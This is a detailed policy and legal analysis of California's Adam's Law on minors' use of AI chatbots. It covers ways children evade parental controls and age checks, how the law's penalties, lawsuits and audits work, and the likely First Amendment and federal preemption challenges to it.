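OpenAI conceded in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that its safeguards "can be bypassed" by someone who deliberately tries. The easiest way is to avoid the linked account. *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls*, from BrightCanary, correctly notes that a child can open a second account that the parent doesn't know about. BrightCanary also tested the alerts with a fake account and reports failed notifications. However, it sells software for monitoring children, so it gains when parents distrust the free controls, and one test cannot show how often alerts fail.

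Adam's Law gives children less reason to open a second account. In an app, the new account should receive the same age signal from the child's device as the old one, so the default limits would apply again. The child could still escape any stricter limits the parent had set, and the parent would receive no alerts from the new account. The two-hour limit applies per child, not per account, so a company that ignored obvious duplicates would struggle to defend itself. Proving that two accounts belong to one child is harder on a shared family computer, because the second user may be a sibling.

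A false age does more damage because it removes all the protections for children at once. OpenAI now estimates users' ages as well as asking for them, so BrightCanary's page is out of date in describing the check as relying only on what users report. Meta likewise applies its teenage protections to people who claim to be adults but whom its software flags as suspected teenagers. A false age is also harder to hide on an account already linked to a parent's. If OpenAI reclassifies a linked teenager as an adult, it ends the parental controls but tells the parent, who can object.

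A company that allows use without logging in can easily keep memory off for visitors without accounts, because they have no history, but it cannot easily tell how long the same child has been chatting that day. It might count time in the browser, but a child could reset the count by clearing the browser's data. Requiring an account would usually be simpler.

A different weakness of Character.AI's Parental Insights, which Futurism pointed out soon after the feature launched, is that the teenager decides whether to turn it on, so a child who most needs watching can leave it off. The problem is milder at OpenAI and Meta, where a teenager can refuse the invitation but basic protections still apply.

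The steps on OpenAI's help page for linking a parent involve an email address or phone number and an accepted invitation, with no mention of proof that the adult is a parent or guardian. This hardly matters while linking mostly restricts the teenager, but once it can unlock eight hours a day, some teenagers will invite an older cousin or an 18-year-old friend. That person would then also receive the crisis alerts, and the real parent would be unable to link because OpenAI allows only one parent per teenager. Companies could check a payment card or ask the adult to confirm their age, but neither proves parenthood. A stricter check of family documents would put off many honest parents.

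The law counts only time with chatbots "under the operator's control", so a child who has used up two hours on ChatGPT can spend two more on Meta AI. No company has to tell another that a child has reached the limit or was talking about suicide an hour earlier. A parent who wants one limit across all chatbots has to set it on the phone or computer itself.

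## Who enforces the duties, and could they be struck down or overridden?

Public prosecutors can enforce every duty in Adam's Law, and a child who is harmed can sue over some of them, including the crisis protocol and the parent-only settings. Only prosecutors can enforce the duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have challenged the law in court. Recent rulings on California's other laws protecting children online suggest that the time limits and the block on push notifications are more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the crisis protocol.

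### Penalties

Under section 21816 of the chaptered text on GovBuddy, the Attorney General, district attorneys and some county and city attorneys can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently left memory on for 400 children could owe up to $2 million, or up to $6 million if it did so intentionally. A second violation affecting the same children could double either figure.

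A large service that set the wrong default for a million children could in theory owe up to $5 billion for negligence alone, but a court would almost certainly award far less.

A failure in a single emergency costs a company very little by comparison. A company that determines a boy is about to attempt suicide and deliberately does nothing has affected one child, so the maximum penalty for that violation is $15,000. Companies therefore have much more financial reason to get their default settings right than to respond well to one child. A prosecutor could argue that the whole protocol was defective and affected every child on the service. The company would reply that it affected only children who talked about suicide, and the law does not define "affected".

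The Attorney General is the only public prosecutor who can ask a court to order a company to change its product. A district attorney can win penalties, which go to the office that brought the case, but the company could pay them and leave the product unchanged until someone else sued.

### Suits by children and parents

A child who suffers "actual harm" can sue over the crisis protocol, the usage reminders and other safeguards, the default settings and parental controls, the AI notices, and the measures against harmful chatbot behaviour. A parent can sue on the child's behalf. They can seek damages and a court order requiring the company to change its product. The child cannot sue under Adam's Law over age checks, risk assessments, data use or audits.

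SB 243 has its own remedy, in section 22605 of the text on LegiScan. SB 1119 does not amend that remedy, which is easier to use for small injuries.

| | Adam's Law, prosecutors | Adam's Law, children | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Any injured person, of any age |
| What they must show | Negligence or intent, to win a penalty | Actual harm; emotional harm must be serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000 | Injury in fact, meaning a real and specific injury |
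| Money available | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child for each violation, plus legal fees | Actual damages, plus legal fees | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

Suppose a 14-year-old writes that she wants to die, and the chatbot changes the subject. She is upset for several days but recovers. Under Adam's Law, she would have to prove serious emotional distress, and might fail. Under SB 243, she could claim at least $1,000 for the missing crisis referral if she proved any real injury, so her lawyer would have reason to rely on both laws.

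SB 1119 makes other claims harder. In January 2027, it deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, along with the $1,000 minimum in damages for breaking them. From July, a child whose chatbot gives no break reminders will have to prove actual harm.

She must also prove that the violation caused the harm. If a company failed to offer a crisis line, it could argue that the child would not have used one. The Koko trial would support that argument, since most people in it did not report using a crisis service after seeing a list of them. A family has a stronger case if the chatbot encouraged self-harm, because the conversation is evidence of what influenced the child.

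The right to sue does not cover section 21812.5. If a company knows from a boy's conversations that he has seriously hurt himself and never tells his mother, she cannot sue under Adam's Law. She also cannot sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, because section 21816 bars private claims under that law that are based on a violation of Adam's Law. She could bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite the notification duty as evidence of what a careful company would do. Otherwise she depends on a prosecutor, who could again seek a penalty of at most $15,000 for one child.

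Legislators weakened the private remedy shortly before the final votes. CalMatters' summaries of the bill show that earlier versions let families seek punitive damages, which punish the defendant, in addition to compensation. One August version also imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor. A family could have sued under that duty even if the company had followed every specific rule. The final amendments removed both the punitive damages and the general duty.

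The deletion of punitive damages may matter less than it seems. California's general law allows them for malice, oppression or fraud, and families can still bring negligence and product liability claims alongside a claim under Adam's Law. But a company would cite the deletion as evidence that legislators did not want punitive damages for breaches of Adam's Law itself.

### How failures would come to light

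Wrong default settings are easy to discover. A parent, journalist or prosecutor can open a child's account, chat for more than two hours and see whether the service stops. They can compare the result with the child safety policy the company must publish.

Failures in a crisis are much harder for outsiders to detect. The company must let third parties report incidents to it, but it does not have to pass those reports to the Attorney General or publish how many it receives. The Attorney General must open a separate complaint channel by the start of 2028, six months after the main duties begin. Many parents will not know there is anything to report, particularly if the company showed their child a crisis line without notifying anyone.

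Preserved conversations could be the best evidence, but the company is allowed to delete them after three years, which can be before a child's deadline to sue. California generally pauses the deadline for a child's injury claim until the child turns 18, then allows at least two years. A girl who hurts herself at 13 could therefore sue until she is 20, but the company could delete the record when she is 16. Her family should ask for a copy early, or have a lawyer tell the company to keep the record.

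A company whose chatbot is already on the market must complete its first independent audit by 1 January 2029, 18 months after the crisis protocol begins. It must repeat the audit every two years and before any major update that would increase the danger to children, according to its own risk assessment. A chatbot launched after that date needs an audit before release.

SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section, and the one that applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, became law. Under both versions, the company must send a summary of each audit to the Attorney General within 30 business days and publish a "high-level" summary within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the company may redact trade secrets and private information. Under earlier drafts, the Attorney General would have received full reports automatically.

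This arrangement is somewhat circular, because a serious problem in the full report might be the Attorney General's cause for requesting it. The Attorney General will have to spot such problems in the company's own summary, which a company officer must confirm is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury.

Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, regardless of how many children use their chatbots or how risky the chatbots are. A small app that sells virtual friendship to teenagers could therefore operate under the crisis rules for four and a half years without an audit.

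### Who might challenge the law

The most likely challenge would rest on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Technology companies have used it to challenge several Californian laws on children online. In November 2026, Meta, TikTok and Google sued over a new state law that restricts features such as personalised feeds for under-16s, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reported that Newsom had signed restrictions on teenagers' social media on the same day as Adam's Law.

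No one has filed a similar suit against Adam's Law, but that is only weak evidence that companies accept it. Its main duties do not start until July 2027, so a company or trade group still has time to ask a judge to block them before then. Suing would be awkward for OpenAI, which endorsed the bill, but not for a competitor.

Each of the likely arguments affects the two main groups of duties differently.

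| Argument | Crisis protocol and parental notice | Parent-only settings |
|---|---|---|
| The state is compelling speech | Affects referrals, notices to parents and warnings to children | Affects only the duty to promote parental controls |
| The state is limiting minors' access to speech | Affects rules on what the chatbot may write about suicide | Affects time limits, notifications and memory |
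| Age checks burden speech | Affects both, because the company must identify children | Same |
| The wording is too vague | Affects "credible and imminent threat" | Affects mainly the memory rules for ages 16 and 17 |

Under SB 1119, if a court invalidates one provision, the rest stay in force, so the crisis protocol could survive a ruling that struck down the two-hour limit.

### Time limits and notifications

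The state's most useful precedent is a ruling on SB 976, its 2024 social media law. That law limits a child to one hour a day of personalised feeds unless a verified parent changes the setting, and SB 1119's parent-only settings work in a very similar way. On 5 August 2026, a federal judge in San Jose refused to block the limit for Meta, TikTok and Google's YouTube. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Davila (2026) found that the companies had not shown their feeds expressed a message of their own. He called the feeds "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests because they were based on predictions about what would keep each user engaged.

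A chatbot company could argue that its product differs from a feed because it writes sentences rather than only ranking other people's posts. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), Davila accepted that content moderation can be expressive and treated a decision to bar self-harm content as a value judgement. A company that trains its chatbot to follow a written set of values could claim that the replies also reflect its own judgement.

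The state would answer that no employee chooses any particular reply. Davila was not persuaded when the social media companies pointed out that people design and monitor their algorithms. The state could add that the two-hour limit applies whatever the chatbot writes, and courts are more lenient towards rules that do not depend on the content of speech.

The limit in Adam's Law is also broader than SB 976's in one respect. A child who has used up the hour under SB 976 can still visit other parts of the service, but Adam's Law stops all chatting after two hours, including help with homework. This makes it closer to a Virginia law that set a one-hour default limit on social media for under-16s. A federal judge blocked enforcement of that law on 27 February 2026 after finding that it probably violated the First Amendment (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's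 one-hour default limit*).

Neither ruling would bind another judge in California, and both are preliminary. Not all appeals courts have opposed such laws. In June 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio ruled for that state's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis attribute the decision to moral panic in *netchoice*, a collection of critical commentary.

The state can also reply that parents keep the final decision. Missoula Current reported that, after an earlier ruling on SB 976, Attorney General Rob Bonta praised the court for understanding the importance of "giving California families this choice". This argument is weaker for a 17-year-old whose parents will not link an account, because nobody in that family can change the limit.

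The default that turns off push notifications looks more vulnerable. In an earlier round of the SB 976 litigation, Davila blocked rules against sending children notifications during certain hours, and Adam's Law is stricter because its default turns them off at all hours. The state could argue that a chatbot's notifications are mostly meant to bring a child back to the product, while many on social media carry messages from friends.

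### Crisis referrals and notices

A company could argue that a required referral forces it to deliver the state's message. Davila's earlier order also blocked a disclosure requirement in SB 976. In October 2026, the trade group NetChoice asked a court to strike down California's law requiring mental health warnings on social media. It argued that the state could not force services to "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

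The crisis referral should be easier to defend in court than a warning label. It gives a child a phone number and includes no statement about whether chatbots are harmful, and Adam's Law lets the company choose the wording. SB 243 has also required similar referrals since January 2026, so a company would have to defeat both laws before it could stop giving them.

The requirement to notify parents before harm occurs is even easier to defend, because the company can connect the child to a crisis line instead. After serious self-harm, the company has no alternative to notifying a parent. But that notice goes to one family, concerns something the company already knows, and is required only where practicable. To strike down this requirement, a court would have to put a company's wish to stay silent above a parent's need to know that their child has been seriously hurt.

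The protocol's stated purpose of reducing the risk that the chatbot will promote suicide to a child is harder to defend, because it regulates the content of speech. If a court decided that a chatbot's replies were the company's protected speech, the state would have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Preventing children's suicides is plainly such an interest. The rule is also fairly narrow, because a chatbot may still discuss suicide, explain where to get help or analyse a play in which a character dies.

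Some of the other content rules would be harder to justify under that test. For example, the ban on flattery "disproportionate to the context" is much less directly related to preventing deaths.

### Age checks

Adam's Law requires a company to determine users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's privacy and safety online, offers a similar choice. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted a block on that requirement. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) stressed that a business could avoid estimating ages by applying the law's privacy protections to all users.

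That ruling helps the state less than it seems to, because an adult treated as a child gets stronger privacy under the Design Code but would also lose access to the chatbot after two hours a day under Adam's Law. A company could argue that it has no realistic way to avoid age checks, so adults must give up some anonymity to use the service normally.

The state has two good replies. The age signal from a user's device requires no new identity document, at least in an app. And the Supreme Court wrote in a 2025 case about pornography that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification. But applying that statement to a general chatbot would be a large step, because most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for children to read.

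NetChoice also lost on this point because it challenged the whole Design Code. To win that kind of case, a challenger must examine everything the law covers and show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the rest. The Design Code may cover taxi apps and ticket sellers as well as publishers, and NetChoice had not examined them all. Adam's Law covers a single kind of product, which always produces language, so a challenger would have an easier task.

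A company could avoid the problem by challenging the law only as it applies to its own chatbot. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of SB 976 standing in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). The court held that NetChoice could not bring such claims about feeds on its members' behalf, because each feed works differently. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued for themselves. Chatbots also differ from one another, so a trade group challenging SB 1119 might face the same obstacle.

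### Vagueness

A law can be unconstitutional if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In the March decision, the Ninth Circuit kept blocking parts of the Design Code that relied on the phrases "materially detrimental" to a child's "well-being" and "best interests of children". Smith wrote that a company could not tell whether the first phrase covered sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings, or whether harm to one unusually sensitive child would be enough.

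Adam's Law avoids some of these problems. Its definition of psychological harm covers only "severe" harm to "a reasonable child". Its ban on dark patterns uses nearly the same definition as the Design Code, but does not require a company to guess what might be detrimental to a child. The warning that linked children must receive includes the word "well-being", but a company can comply by repeating the warning.

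"Credible and imminent threat" is also clearer than "well-being" because it refers to a specific act that is about to happen. The duty begins only when the company itself determines that there is such a threat, so a company that honestly misjudged a conversation would have a defence. The phrase leaves unclear how soon a threatened act must be to count as "imminent", but a law may leave some borderline cases unresolved. When NetChoice objected to the phrase "significant part" in SB 976, Davila called such terms "an unavoidable part of the law".

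The memory rule for 16- and 17-year-olds is the easiest to challenge. A company must decide whether its controls are "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its safety measures, and the text does not make clear whether effective controls allow the company to turn memory on without a parent's involvement.

The risk assessment may be vulnerable for a different reason. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a duty in the Design Code to assess and mitigate the risk that children will see harmful material, because that duty made companies judge content. Adam's Law also requires companies to assess and mitigate risks to children. The state could argue that a chatbot company is testing its own product rather than judging what other people publish. If that argument failed, the crisis protocol would remain, but prosecutors would lose their best means of making a company look for weaknesses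 that the law does not list.

### Could federal law override it?

Companies could argue that federal law prevents California from imposing these duties. Meta, TikTok and Google make this argument against the new feed law under Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. That protection is a poor fit for chatbots, because the company's own system writes the replies. NetChoice made similar arguments against the Design Code under Section 230 and the federal children's privacy law. The trial judge found that neither argument was likely to succeed, partly because the two sides had written so little about them.

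Section 21818 deals with direct conflicts, since it provides that Adam's Law never requires a company to violate federal law.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a federal bill to displace many of those laws, but instructed the drafters to leave child safety protections alone. That exception does not cover the task force's lawsuits, so the order does not protect Adam's Law from a challenge. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the task force would have to persuade a judge, probably with arguments much like the companies'.

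Congress could override Adam's Law, but it does not appear to have passed any general ban on state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. If a later bill made an exception for child safety, the exception would probably cover the crisis protocol and the parent-only settings, because their whole purpose is to protect children. It would be easier to argue that the exception does not cover the age checks, because they also affect every adult who uses a chatbot.

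A federal law on children's chatbots could threaten Adam's Law more than a general AI bill with such an exception. California could keep its stricter rules if Congress set a minimum standard, but a single national standard could replace the two-hour limit and the choice between a parent and a crisis line. The CHAT Act's requirement to tell parents about any suicidal ideation would not by itself conflict with Adam's Law, because a company could both notify the parent and offer the crisis line.
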